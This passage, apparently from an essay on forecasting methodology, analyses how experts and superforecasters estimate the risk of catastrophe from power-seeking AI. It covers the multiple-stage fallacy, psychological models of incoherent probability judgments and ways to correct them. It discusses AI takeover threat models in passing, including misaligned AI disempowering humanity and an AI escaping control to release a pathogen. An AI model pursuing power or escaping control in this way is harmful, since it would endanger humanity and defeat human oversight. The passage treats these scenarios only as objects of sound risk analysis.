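| Nanda | 9.0% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 11.4% | 12% |
| Lifland | 30.0% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 43.5% | 65% |
| Soares (three premises) | 76.7% | above 77% |

Most of the pairs match closely, but this is weak evidence that the reviewers' direct judgments agreed with their step-by-step ones, because many reviewers probably calculated their overall figure by multiplying their other answers, though they didn't have to. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, answered the overall question with "My answers imply a probability of .4%", which is a calculation rather than a direct estimate. The engineer's 2% is slightly below the product only because of rounding.

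The two reviewers missing from the table gave incomplete answers. David Wallace, a philosopher, skipped the last premise. His other five answers multiply to 1.7%, and his overall figure was 2%. An anonymous computer scientist mostly gave limits, such as "well below 1%", which are compatible with an overall figure of less than 0.001%.

Of the nine, only Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has a large gap between his step-by-step estimate (43.5%) and his direct estimate (65%). If he answered the question on the form as written, the two contradict each other. Changing only his last three answers wouldn't fix this, because his first three multiply to 52%, which is the most the step-by-step estimate could then reach. If his direct estimate was for existential catastrophe from AI by any route, the two figures are consistent, but they imply a 38% risk in futures where at least one premise fails.

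In the table's summary of his objections, he worries about multiplying many stages and argues for deferring at least slightly to pessimists. Neither objection is that other routes to catastrophe account for 21.5% of the probability. He seems to have distrusted the product of his answers and moved away from it without changing the answers.

Eli Lifland, another forecaster, handled the same problem more clearly by giving the two events separate figures. He gave 30% for the route through all six premises and about 35–40% for any existential catastrophe brought about by AI. The extra 5 to 10 percentage points cover catastrophes that don't follow that route. One of his objections was that the premises leave out some scenarios, such as people using systems that don't look attractive to use.

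Soares explains why his overall probability is higher than his step-by-step estimate, but doesn't say by how much. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gives the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and calls their product, 77%, "a bit too low". He thinks he probably failed to allow for the bias that comes from multiplying stages, and he also gives some probability to catastrophes that don't satisfy all three premises. Those catastrophes make a higher total consistent with his three answers, but the bias is a reason to change the answers.

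### Superforecasters and Samotsvety

Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, had 21 of them complete nearly the same survey. After team discussion and a final round of updates in May 2023, their median probabilities for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to 0.2%, but the median overall estimate was 1%, about five times as high.

One person who gave all seven of those answers would be incoherent, but a group's medians can differ this much even if each person's answers are consistent. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps at 50% and 10%, 10% and 50%, and 10% and 10%. The median of their three products is 5%, but multiplying the median for each step gives 1%. The superforecasters' medians also may not all come from exactly the same people, since others added forecasts after the first round.

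The superforecasters' survey included an extra question asking whether the product of a person's answers differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. No count of the replies seems to have been published. A public spreadsheet lists each forecaster's probabilities, so an analyst could compare each product with the direct estimate, although a few entries are hard to interpret. Carlsmith replaced one forecaster's answers of "0.01%" because the written review seemed to contradict them. One of the corrected answers is "<.5% or 5%", which is too ambiguous to use in testing coherence.

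The superforecasters also answered two questions that form a shorter chain. Their figures were 40% for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, 6% for an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, more than the 1% for Carlsmith's argument. The higher figure is unsurprising because the shorter chain allows another 130 years and doesn't require his six premises.

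Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong track records, discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several weekly meetings. Almost all of its forecasters seemed to think disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070 was at least 5% likely, and many put it at 10% or more. The group didn't publish its probabilities for the report's premises, so we can't compare these estimates with the products of those probabilities.

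In September 2022, eleven members answered some related questions:

| Question | Combined forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS systems | 25% | 3–91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45–80% |

Nobody gave a probability for AGI by 2070, but it should lie between the last two figures. Multiplying each of them by 38% gives 12% and 28%, and the 25% for takeover falls between these. This is only weak evidence that the estimates are consistent, because the 38% covers any existential catastrophe from AI, not just a takeover, and each combined figure leaves out the most extreme forecast at either end. Samotsvety also published only combined figures and ranges, not individual pairs of answers.

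### Why a product might be too low

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who considers catastrophe very likely, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the mistake of splitting an event into many stages and multiplying their probabilities until the event looks improbable. Carlsmith takes the objection seriously and distinguishes several problems within it.

People may fail to update on the earlier steps. Suppose that AI is either hard or easy to control, with equal probability. If it is hard to control, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every step has a probability of 50%, and someone who multiplies these gets 12.5%. But once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step has an 82% chance. After two steps, the third has an 89% chance. The correct product is 50% × 82% × 89%, or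 about 36.5%. The person who got 12.5% did not use the chain rule, because they didn't condition the second and third probabilities on the earlier steps having happened.

People may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Someone who gives 60% to each of six steps ends up with 4.7%, close to Carlsmith's original answer. One XPT participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had copied Carlsmith's model with their own numbers, and suspected that the model tends to produce figures around 5%. The invited reviewers' six-premise products range from 0.00002% to 43.5%, so the format doesn't force anyone to a particular number, though it might still lower people's estimates.

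The number of stages can't explain most of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares either. Carlsmith's three-premise version has nearly the same structure as Soares's but gives about 5%, while Soares gets 77%. Soares says a gap this large implies substantial disagreement about AI. However, Carlsmith's shorter version is an imperfect test of his own bias, because he admits he had become used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

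Soares and Lifland also object that Carlsmith lists things that must go wrong, so a single failed premise blocks his route to catastrophe. One could instead list things that must go right, such as researchers learning to control advanced AI and every leading developer using the method. Five such requirements at 80% each give humanity only a 33% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The same reluctance to use high probabilities would then make catastrophe look too likely. Carlsmith did restate his argument in positive terms, but he did so by reversing each premise, so that version doesn't answer this objection.

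More recently, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* makes the same complaint about a blogger who splits the case for doom into five stages. Five stages at 48% each would multiply to roughly the blogger's figure of 2.6%. That figure could still be right, since 48% might be right for each stage. A critic has to show which stage deserves a higher number.

### Why a direct estimate might be too high

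Carlsmith replies that if a catastrophe requires six separate events, a person who estimates its probability directly, without listing them, may overlook several ways it could fail to happen. Even if multiplying the probabilities of the steps introduces a bias, a direct guess isn't necessarily more accurate.

A direct estimate can hide assumptions about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this claim and that none of the leading defences establishes it. Earlier, as an invited reviewer, he had asked for a more positive argument for the claim and gave a probability of only 0.1% to the third premise, about the difficulty of building safe APS systems.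 Someone who answers "5%" to a question about AI catastrophe may never have considered whether most AI systems would seek power.

Even if the defences of instrumental convergence fail, the claim might still be true, so a figure of 0.1% needs separate support. The step-by-step method does show where Thorstad and Carlsmith disagree, which their overall estimates alone would not. Thorstad gives the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%, while Carlsmith gives each 40%.

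When a person is uncertain about the steps, a step-by-step estimate can also differ from a direct one because it gives the typical risk rather than the average. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, puts the best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty about the steps spans several orders of magnitude, and concludes that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Suppose a person thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 30%. The risk is then probably below 3%, but the person's probability of catastrophe is the average, 6.8%. A direct estimate of 6.8% is therefore consistent with a typical risk of 1%.

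Some people who don't expect catastrophe also distrust multiplying the probabilities of separate premises. Garfinkel, whose overall figure was less than a tenth of Carlsmith's, found it hard to judge the fourth and fifth premises separately. He didn't know whether to picture a trillion dollars of damage as a financial crash, a pandemic or a ruined company, which would imply very different risks of permanent disempowerment. He would rather have skipped the fourth premise and estimated disempowerment directly.

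## How contradictory answers come about

Someone who understands every question can still give contradictory answers. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly with questions about people's jobs, the weather and other everyday matters. The best-known case is the conjunction fallacy, in which a person rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone and so breaks the subset rule. According to *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, it still has no generally accepted explanation.

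At least five processes could make a person's answers about AI risk contradict each other, and several may affect the same person. They differ in which rules of probability they lead people to break, and in whether the person would repeat the contradiction if asked again.

### Random error around a coherent belief

Suppose a person believes that the risk of extinction by 2100 is 8% from AI and 10% from all causes, but gives answers somewhat above or below these figures. If the person happens to answer 11% for AI and 9% for all causes, the answers contradict each other even though the beliefs are coherent.

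Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, developed this idea into a theory called *probability theory plus noise*. In their simplest model, a person judges the probability of rain by recalling past days and counting the rainy ones. The person misreads each remembered day with probability d, so that a rainy day counts as dry or a dry day as rainy. If the true share of rainy days is P, the average estimate is

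P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d.

When d is 10%, an event with a true share of 5% gets an average estimate of 14%, and one with a true share of 10% gets 18%. Low probabilities come out too high because there are far more dry days that can be mistaken for rainy ones than rainy days that can be mistaken for dry ones. At high probabilities, most days are rainy, so the same errors make the estimates too low. At 50%, the errors cancel out on average.

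The errors shrink the gap between the two events from 5 percentage points to 4. Single estimates also scatter around these averages, so a narrower event will sometimes get a higher estimate than a broader one. This happens most often when the true probabilities are close. If they are equal, it can happen half the time, which is the most the simple model allows.

The theory also predicts that a person's estimates for separate causes of extinction will add up to more than their estimate for all the causes combined. For n causes that can't occur together, the excess should be (n − 1)d on average, which is 30 percentage points for four causes and a d of 10%. But estimates for an event and its opposite should still sum to 100% on average, because one is too high by as much as the other is too low.

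Costello and Watts tested the theory on combinations of estimates in which the errors should cancel. For any two events,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Two of these terms are added and two are subtracted, so the extra d's cancel out. This combination of a person's estimates should average zero even if that person often breaks the subset rule. The expression P(A and B) + P(B and not A) − P(B) is also zero for coherent probabilities, but two of its terms are added and only one is subtracted, so it should average d when calculated from a person's estimates.

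In the first experiment, 83 people estimated the chance of various kinds of weather on a random day in Ireland, using 12 pairs such as "cloudy" and "cold". In 49% of cases, they rated the combination as more likely than one of its parts. Yet the four-term expression averaged only 0.66 on a 100-point scale.

The results of the second experiment, with 66 students and nine pairs, were less tidy. The four-term expression averaged −3.9 points, and another expression that should also have been zero averaged 3.8. Costello and Watts report a combined average of −0.01, but this is near zero only because the two deviations cancel out. Expressions with one d left over averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 points, which suggests that d was about 25%. Those with two left over averaged about twice as much, as the theory predicts, but this adds little evidence because each is the sum of two of the other expressions.

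Students with a higher estimated d broke the subset rule more often (correlation 0.57). Part of this correlation is built in, because a high answer for "A and B" raises both the estimated d and the chance of breaking the rule.

These experiments were about the weather, not AI risk, and the formula can't apply unchanged to very small probabilities. With a d of 25%, nobody's average estimate could be below 25%, but the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 0.38%. Costello and Watts stress that misreading memories is only one possible source of noise, so a person's answers could vary randomly for some other reason.

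### How often random error would reverse two answers

For small probabilities, multiplicative errors are a more natural assumption than additive ones. The following calculation illustrates what such errors would do and is not a finding about real respondents.

Suppose each answer has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about a factor of two. A person who really believes 10% would then answer between 5% and 20% about two-thirds of the time. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42.

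If the person's true figure for AI is 80% of the true total, the two are 0.097 apart on the logarithmic scale. The answer for AI will exceed the answer for the total whenever its error is higher than the total's error by more than 0.097, which happens about 41% of the time. The last column of the table shows how often this happens if the person answers each question four times, with a new error each time, and an analyst averages the answers on the logarithmic scale.

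| True AI risk as a share of the total | Reversals, single answers | Reversals, averages of four |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 41% | 32% |
| 50% | 24% | 8% |
| 38% | 16% | 2% |
| 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |

The 38% is the ratio of the superforecasters' medians in the XPT, 0.38% to 1%. If 150 people all had that ratio, random error of this size would make about 24 of them contradict themselves. Real forecasters' ratios vary, so that number is not a prediction for the XPT.

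The two errors may also be correlated. A gloomy mood might raise both answers, and the error they share can't reverse their order. With a correlation of 0.75, the rates would fall to those in the last column. Rounding also hides some reversals. A person who would have said 10.3% for AI and 9.6% for all causes will probably write 10% for both, and equal answers satisfy the subset rule.

### A few imagined cases

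People can't recall past extinctions, but they can imagine future ones. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that a person judges a probability by remembering or imagining a small number of cases, N, and counting those in which the event happens, S. The obvious answer would then be S/N, but this is too extreme when N is small. Powell (2023), in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, gives the example of someone who imagines swimming across a lake twice, succeeds both times, and concludes that success is certain. Zhu and colleagues think that people hedge, as if they had seen β additional cases in which the event happened and β in which it did not:

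estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β).

Suppose a respondent imagines five futures for each question, and β is 1. AI wipes out humanity in one of the first five, so the answer for AI is 2/7, or 29%. For the question about all causes, humanity survives in all five new futures, so the answer is 1/7, or 14%. These answers break the subset rule. This could not have happened if the respondent had used the same five futures for both questions, because the future with extinction from AI would also have counted in the answer for all causes.

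Averaged over many sets of imagined cases, the formula gives the same result as Costello and Watts's, with d equal to β/(N + 2β). The two theories therefore make the same average predictions for single events and for combinations with "and" and "or", and the results from Ireland support both. The theories differ on why low answers come out too high. Costello and Watts treat this as a by-product of error, while Zhu and colleagues treat it as a sensible correction that makes each estimate more accurate on average but makes the estimates less coherent with each other.

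Hedging could also explain why a person's direct estimate is higher than their step-by-step one. Someone who imagines eight cases per question, with a β of 1, gives an average answer of 0.8P + 10%. If a catastrophe requires six steps, each with a true probability of 60% given the earlier ones, its true probability is 4.7%. This person's answers for the steps would average 58%, which multiplies to 3.8% over six steps, but their direct estimates would average 13.7%. This gap could arise even if they had no other route to catastrophe in mind.

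Zhu and colleagues compared the two theories on conditional probabilities, where their predictions differ. In Costello and Watts's theory, a person recalls many cases, picks out those in which the condition holds, and counts how many of those include the event, making errors at both stages. In the Bayesian sampler, the person imagines only cases in which the condition holds, then hedges the result in the usual way.

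Fifty-nine students at the University of Warwick answered 40 questions about English weather three times each. The questions used two pairs of words with similar meanings, "icy" with "frosty" and "normal" with "typical". The probability theory plus noise model predicted that four expressions involving conditional probabilities would average zero for each pair. Seven of the eight averages differed from zero, in the directions predicted by the Bayesian sampler model. The Bayesian sampler also gave the best account of the average answers of 40 of the 59 students, and of 52 of the 84 participants in another experiment with less closely related words.

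The students' single answers favoured the Bayesian sampler less clearly. It described the spread of those answers better only if the students had imagined at most about 17 cases. When the comparison allowed larger numbers, it did as well as probability theory plus noise in one experiment and worse in the other.

These experiments were not about AI risk either. The Bayesian sampler also does not explain very small probabilities well, because the lowest answer it allows is β/(N + 2β), where N is the number of cases a person imagines. Zhu and colleagues estimated a β of 0.27 from how often English speakers use phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely". At that value, a person who imagines ten cases can't answer below 2.6%, and an answer of 0.1% requires about 270 cases. A superforecaster who gives 0.1% has probably done something more deliberate, such as starting from how often species die out.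 The theory is more plausible for members of the public who answer in whole percentages.

### A vivid scenario that comes to mind only once

A respondent asked about extinction from AI may think of a detailed story in which an AI system escapes human control and releases a pathogen. The respondent finds the story fairly believable and answers 10%. Asked later about extinction from all causes, the same person thinks of asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war, finds each of them remote, and answers 5%. The respondent still finds the AI story believable but did not think of it when answering the second question.

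What people recall affects their estimates. In an experiment that Zhu and colleagues describe, Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "-ing", and how many would have "n" as the sixth letter. People gave higher estimates for words ending in "-ing", although every such word has "n" as its sixth letter. The ending makes it much easier to think of examples.

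Mentioning examples in the question can have a similar effect. People give one probability that someone is "a tax, corporate, patent, or other type of lawyer" and a different one that the person is a lawyer, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. According to Zhu and colleagues, common examples tend to raise the estimate, and rare ones can lower it. Adding "including AI" to a question about all causes might therefore raise the answers, and adding "including asteroids and volcanoes" might lower them.

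Experts can make this kind of mistake too. *From is to ought, and back* reports that most physicians think a patient with a blood clot in the lung is more likely to have both shortness of breath and weakness on one side of the body than to have the weakness. Shortness of breath is typical of the illness, so adding it makes the description sound right. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, found that the way a question was put also led people to make hypothetical insurance choices that violated basic laws of probability.

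People can also judge a detailed description more probable because part of it is likely. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* attributes conjunction fallacies partly to people taking a weighted average of the parts' probabilities instead of multiplying them. Suppose a respondent gives 60% to companies building AI that outperforms people at most work, and 2% to AI killing everyone. A weighted average might give 15% for "companies build such AI and it kills everyone", which is more than the 2% for AI killing everyone in any way. Zhu and colleagues object that averaging predicts the fallacy at least half the time for any pair of events, whereas it is much rarer for some pairs.

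If vivid scenarios produce the reversals, most reversals should favour the cause the respondent finds easiest to picture, and they should recur when the person answers again. Vivid scenarios could also lead people to break the horizon rule. A question about 2050 might remind someone of a particular forecast of AI takeover in the 2030s, while a question about 2100 makes them think of the distant future in general.

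### Supposing the condition

A respondent could estimate P(U|C) by supposing that C has happened, picturing the result, and judging how likely U then seems. Nothing in this process keeps the estimate consistent with the person's other answers. Dividing P(U and C) by P(C) would make it consistent automatically.

Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, tested whether people calculate the ratio. They briefly showed 45 students sets of 20 coloured shapes, too quickly for counting. For each set, a student estimated, on separate occasions, the chance that a random shape was (for example) red, the chance that it was a red square, and the chance that it was a square assuming that it was red. The students didn't know that they were seeing the same sets again. The table gives their average answers for sets with few, more and many shapes of the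 second kind:

| | True conditional probability | Direct conditional answer | Calculated from the other two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33% | 35% | 70% |
| Medium | 67% | 63% | 93% |
| High | 89% | 82% | 103% |

The calculated figures are much too high, and the last is impossible. A few very low answers for "red" can inflate an average of ratios, so Zhao and colleagues also counted trials, and found that the calculated figure was above the direct answer in about 80% of them. The direct answers were also more accurate in the low and medium sets, which suggests that a conditional answer that doesn't fit the others is not necessarily the one to change.

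In a second experiment, with 45 other students, the calculation came closer to the students' direct answers when it used only answers of the same kind. Zhao and colleagues divided the answer for "red square" by the sum of the answers for "red square" and "red but not square". For the low sets this gave 45%, while the usual ratio gave 65% and the direct answers were 33%.

The study's third experiment used questions more like those in surveys about AI risk, although the study was not about that subject. Zhao and colleagues asked 557 people recruited online about 12 pairs of future events, such as humans walking on Mars by 2050 and NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030. The conditional probabilities people gave directly averaged 45%, but those calculated from the ratio of the other answers averaged 91%. Each person answered only one question about each pair, so this mismatch is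 between groups.

These experiments are good evidence that people don't usually divide one probability by another, but weaker evidence about what they do instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a person may picture a few ways the condition could come true and average the chance of the event across them. They admit this doesn't explain how the person judges the chance in each case.

Hedging would produce a similar gap. In the low sets, 10% of the shapes were of both kinds and 30% were of the second kind. If the students' average answers followed 0.8P + 10%, where P is the true percentage, they would be 18% and 34%. The conditional probability calculated from these would be 53%, again higher than the direct answer, which would be 37%. Some of the mismatch may therefore have come from the hedging of small probabilities.

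If people answer conditional questions by imagining that the condition is true, their contradictions should mostly be violations of the law of total probability. The respondent who gave advanced AI 40%, extinction given such AI 20%, and extinction overall only 5% may have pictured a world with advanced AI for the second answer and the world much as it is now for the third. Answering this way gives no reason to expect a lower probability by 2100 than by 2050, or a higher probability of extinction from AI than from all causes.

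### Careless answers

A careless respondent types a number with little attention to the question. If the numbers are random, two answers that should be in order will be in the wrong order about half the time. Three different numbers typed at random for 2030, 2050 and 2100 will break the horizon rule five times out of six, because only one of their six possible orders runs from lowest to highest.

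Some AI researchers gave falling probabilities for AI milestones in the 2023 ESPAI survey. If they answered about as many questions as the average respondent, they did so in roughly 40% of their answers. Random typing would produce falling probabilities in 83% of answers, so most of these researchers were probably not typing at random throughout, though some may have been careless part of the time or misread the questions.

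Careless answers can look coherent. Costello and Watts excluded one student who answered 100 to all but four questions, and another who answered 0 to all but two. Someone who gives the same number for every question about AI risk will pass most tests that compare two answers, so removing only incoherent respondents would leave such people in the sample.

Carelessness is more likely to explain contradictory answers in a short online survey than in a tournament that lasts months and offers prizes. But even in a tournament, a participant who must make dozens of forecasts may hurry through some of them.

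### Telling the processes apart

A count of contradictions can't show which process produced them. An analyst would have to change something about the questions and see whether the contradictions change too. The processes suggest these results:

| | Ask again later | Show both questions together | Use events whose true probabilities are further apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Reversals come and go | Fewer, if the person applies the rule | Far fewer |
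| A few imagined cases | Reversals come and go | Fewer, if the person reuses the same cases | Far fewer |
| A vivid scenario | The same reversal returns | Fewer, since the scenario is in mind for both | Little change if the scenario stays vivid |
| Supposing the condition | The same mismatch returns | Little change unless the person does the arithmetic | Fewer contradictions, though the answers may still fit badly |
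| Careless answers | No pattern | Little change | Little change |

Repeating questions could also help to separate random error from imagined cases. In Costello and Watts's simple model, a person's repeated answers vary equally for every event. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* notes that in the Bayesian sampler they vary more for events of middling probability than for very likely or unlikely ones. The second round must come after respondents have forgotten their first answers but before they have changed their minds.

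Averaging a person's repeated answers should remove random error, but it can increase the number of reversals at first. Costello and Watts discuss an earlier experiment by other psychologists in which people answered each question twice, and the averages contained more conjunction fallacies than the single answers. They reproduced this in a simulation, with fallacy rates of 16% for single answers and 19% for averages. The increase comes from rounding. When people answer in steps of 10%, their answers to two questions are often equal, which satisfies the subset rule, but averages are equal less often, so small differences in the wrong direction appear. An analyst who repeats the questions should therefore report ties and the size of each reversal.

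People sometimes contradict themselves even when they see both questions together. In Tversky and Kahneman's most famous experiment, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had been concerned about discrimination as a student. *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty* reports that 85% of those who saw both statements together thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Costello and Watts argue that misunderstandings inflated this figure, since experiments designed to rule them out typically find rates of 10% to 50%. But they also quote a participant in a betting experiment who knew that the single event was always the better bet and still felt "really drawn to the double one".

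If a reversal disappears when the questions appear together, the person can apply the subset rule, but we still don't know why they broke it before. Asking for reasons may help. If vivid scenarios are the cause, a respondent's explanation of the AI figure should describe a scenario that is missing from their explanation of the total. The analyst should ask for both explanations before pointing out the conflict, because people are good at finding reasons afterwards. Even an honest explanation may be wrong if, as Costello and Watts think, people usually have no access to the reasons behind their estimates.

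Researchers can't set the gap between a respondent's true beliefs, but they can ask about causes that nearly everyone considers minor. Someone who thinks asteroids make up 1% of the total risk would almost never put them above the total through random error of the size in the illustration. If many respondents did so after reading a story about an asteroid, the story would be a more likely explanation than random error. A reversal rate well above 50% would also count against the simplest random-error account. Costello and Watts's later version can allow higher rates, though, because it assumes people make larger errors about combined events.

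A survey can include questions with an obvious answer, such as an instruction to type a particular number, to detect careless answers. If the contradictions come mainly from people who fail these checks, carelessness is a good explanation. But passing shows only that a person was reading, and someone can read a question about extinction carefully without having much idea how to answer it.

### Does a contradiction mean that the person had no belief?

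It is tempting to conclude that a respondent who gives 10% for AI and 5% for all causes had no belief about either and made up the numbers on the spot. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The person's answers contradict each other.
2. If the person had already held beliefs about these probabilities, the answers would have reported them accurately.
3. A person's beliefs at any one time don't contradict each other.
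4. Therefore, the person did not already hold beliefs about these probabilities.

The first premise is true only if the person understood both questions as intended and held both answers at the same time. Suppose they did.

The claim that people report their beliefs accurately is the weakest part of the argument. A person can have a stable belief and report it with error, just as a bathroom scale can give different readings for someone whose weight has not changed. In the illustration, a person with stable beliefs of 8% for AI and 10% for all causes gives contradictory answers about 41% of the time. The Bayesian sampler supports the same reply, though less obviously. Zhu and colleagues think the brain does not store probabilities, so a person does construct each number when asked. But the person constructs it from imagined cases, which come from an existing understanding of the world that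 can stay the same while the numbers vary. Powell notes that both theories treat people's underlying degrees of belief as probabilistic even though their stated numbers break the rules of probability.

People's beliefs probably also contradict each other sometimes. Someone might have decided years ago that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity, and separately picked up the view that extinction this century is about 5% likely. Both would be real beliefs, but the person may never have compared them.

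Even if the second and third premises were true, it would follow only that the respondent lacked a prior belief about at least one of the two probabilities. A respondent may have thought about AI for years without ever considering the total risk of extinction. They may also have had a belief that was not a number, such as "AI is the biggest danger, but we will probably survive". Both 6% and 12% might express that belief equally well.

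A contradiction could still be some evidence that a person had no belief. How much depends on how often people with and without beliefs contradict themselves. Suppose that people who make up both numbers reverse them half the time, and that a respondent is initially equally likely to have stable beliefs or not. If the true figure for AI is 80% of the total, people with stable beliefs reverse their answers 41% of the time, and a reversal raises the probability that the respondent had no belief only from 50% to 55%. If the true figure is 38% of the total, they reverse their answers only 16% of the time, and the probability rises to 76%.

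Even these figures are probably too high. Someone with no opinion about extinction may realise that the total risk should be larger than the risk from AI, and make up a pair such as 10% and 5%. If people without beliefs do this often enough, they will contradict themselves less than people with firm beliefs about AI, whose two true figures are close together. Coherent answers are therefore also poor evidence that someone already had a belief.

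None of this shows that respondents have stable beliefs about extinction from AI. The theories of Costello and Watts and of Zhu and colleagues did well on questions about the weather, which participants had experienced every day. Respondents have no comparable set of remembered cases for human extinction, so their noisy answers may reflect much less of an underlying belief. Repeated answers would be better evidence of a stable belief, or the lack of one, than a single contradiction. If one person's answers about AI stay near 10% over several months and another's stay near 0.1%, each probably has a lasting view, even if some of their answers conflict. If a person's answers range from 0.1% to 50% with no new information, it is hard to say what belief that person could be reporting.

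## Measuring, correcting and discounting incoherent answers

An analyst who finds contradictory answers has to judge how serious the contradiction is and decide what to do with the answers. Counting violations helps little with either, because a gap of a tenth of a percentage point counts the same as a gap of fifty points.

### The distance to the nearest coherent answers

Hess and Levine measure incoherence as the distance from a person's answers to the nearest coherent set. The distance is zero if the answers are coherent. Otherwise, the distance is the size of the contradiction, and the nearest coherent set is the corrected version of the answers. Both depend on how the analyst defines distance.

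The simplest definition squares the change in each answer and adds up the squares. Take the respondent who gives 10% for extinction from AI and 5% for extinction from all causes. In a coherent pair, the AI figure is no higher than the total. The nearest such pair must have two equal figures, because a pair with a gap could always get closer to 10% and 5% by closing some of it. So the problem is to find the number x that minimises

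(x − 0.10)² + (x − 0.05)².

The solution is the average, 7.5%, and the squared distance is 0.025² + 0.025² = 0.00125.

Another definition is the binary Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a corrected probability p and a stated probability q, it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the extra surprise that someone who believes q should expect if the true probability is p. When two answers must become equal, minimising the sum of these terms averages their log-odds. The odds for 10% and 5% are 1 to 9 and 1 to 19. Their geometric mean is about 1 to 13.1, or a probability of 7.1%.

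Swapping p and q in the formula gives the plain average again. Hess and Levine show that the swapped version gives the most likely probabilities if each answer is the share of independent trials in which the event happened. Suppose the respondent imagined 20 futures for each question, with extinction from AI in two of the first 20 and extinction from any cause in one of the second 20. Pooling them gives three in 40, or 7.5%. If the AI answer came from 100 imagined futures and the other from 20, the pooled figure would be 11 in 120, or 9.2%. An answer based on more thought should move less, but surveys rarely record how much thought went into each answer.

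The choice of distance measure matters more when the answers are further apart. For answers of 10% and 0.1%, the plain average is about 5%, but averaging the log-odds gives about 1%.

The choice of measure also affects how sceptics compare with worried people. Someone who gives 0.4% for AI and 0.2% for all causes has made the same twofold reversal as someone who gives 10% and 5%, but the first person's squared distance is 625 times smaller and their KL divergence about 27 times smaller. That is reasonable if the analyst cares about percentage points, but an analyst comparing how well the two people reason should use ratios, which treat both reversals as equally large.

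With conditional probabilities, the choice also determines which answer changes most. The respondent who gave 40% for advanced AI, 20% for extinction given such AI, and 5% for extinction overall needs an overall estimate at least as high as the product of the other two. The smallest squared change gives about 39.5%, 19% and 7.5%, which barely changes the first two. The smallest change in ratios gives about 34%, 17% and 5.8%. Nothing the respondent said favours either correction.

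These corrected figures don't show what the respondent believes. If the person who answered 10% and 5% misread "all causes" as "all other causes", their actual figures are 10% and 15%. Those are further from the stated answers than the corrected figures, 7.5% and 7.5%. If a person believes 8% and 10%, and random error turns these into 11% and 9%, the correction gives 10% for both, which is closer to their beliefs but wrongly implies that other causes add nothing to the risk. Every correction of this kind has this flaw, because it moves two reversed answers only until they are equal.

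### A sure loss and a worse score

One classic argument for coherence treats probabilities as prices. A respondent who gives extinction from AI 10% should think $10 a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if it happens. If they give extinction from all causes 5%, they should be willing to sell a $100 bet on that for $5. Suppose they make both trades, which leaves them $5 down at the start:

| | Bet they bought | Bet they sold | Overall result |
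|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | +$100 | −$100 | −$5 |
| Something else causes extinction | $0 | −$100 | −$105 |
| Humanity survives | $0 | $0 | −$5 |

They lose at least $5 whatever happens. Hess and Levine's analysis uses the *Dutch book theorem*, the result that somebody can construct such a set of bets against a set of prices if and only if the prices are incoherent.

Nobody can collect a bet on extinction, however. A person who cares only about money they can spend should pay nothing for the first bet and be willing to sell the second at any price, so you couldn't infer their probabilities from their prices. Reversing the bets, so that they pay if extinction does *not* happen, doesn't solve the problem. A bet that AI won't cause extinction and a bet that nothing will can both pay a living winner only if humanity survives, so both are worth the same to the bettor, whatever share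 of the risk comes from AI. The argument is more realistic for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, since most bettors would survive to settle their bets. For extinction, it works only as a thought experiment about someone who puts two inconsistent values on the same outcomes.

The other classic argument uses accuracy scores instead of bets. A scoring rule is *proper* if people expect their best score when they report what they believe. Squared error, where lower is better, is proper. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of someone who believes an event has a 60% chance. That person expects a squared error of 0.24 if they say 60%, and 0.2425 if they say 65%.

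Predd and colleagues prove that for any incoherent set of probabilities, and any continuous proper scoring rule, some coherent set scores better in every possible outcome. Nothing beats a coherent set in this way. For the respondent's 10% and 5%, the coherent set is 7.5% for both:

| | Total squared error, 10% and 5% | Total squared error, 7.5% for both | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 1.7125 | 1.71125 | 0.00125 |
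| Something else causes extinction | 0.9125 | 0.86125 | 0.05125 |
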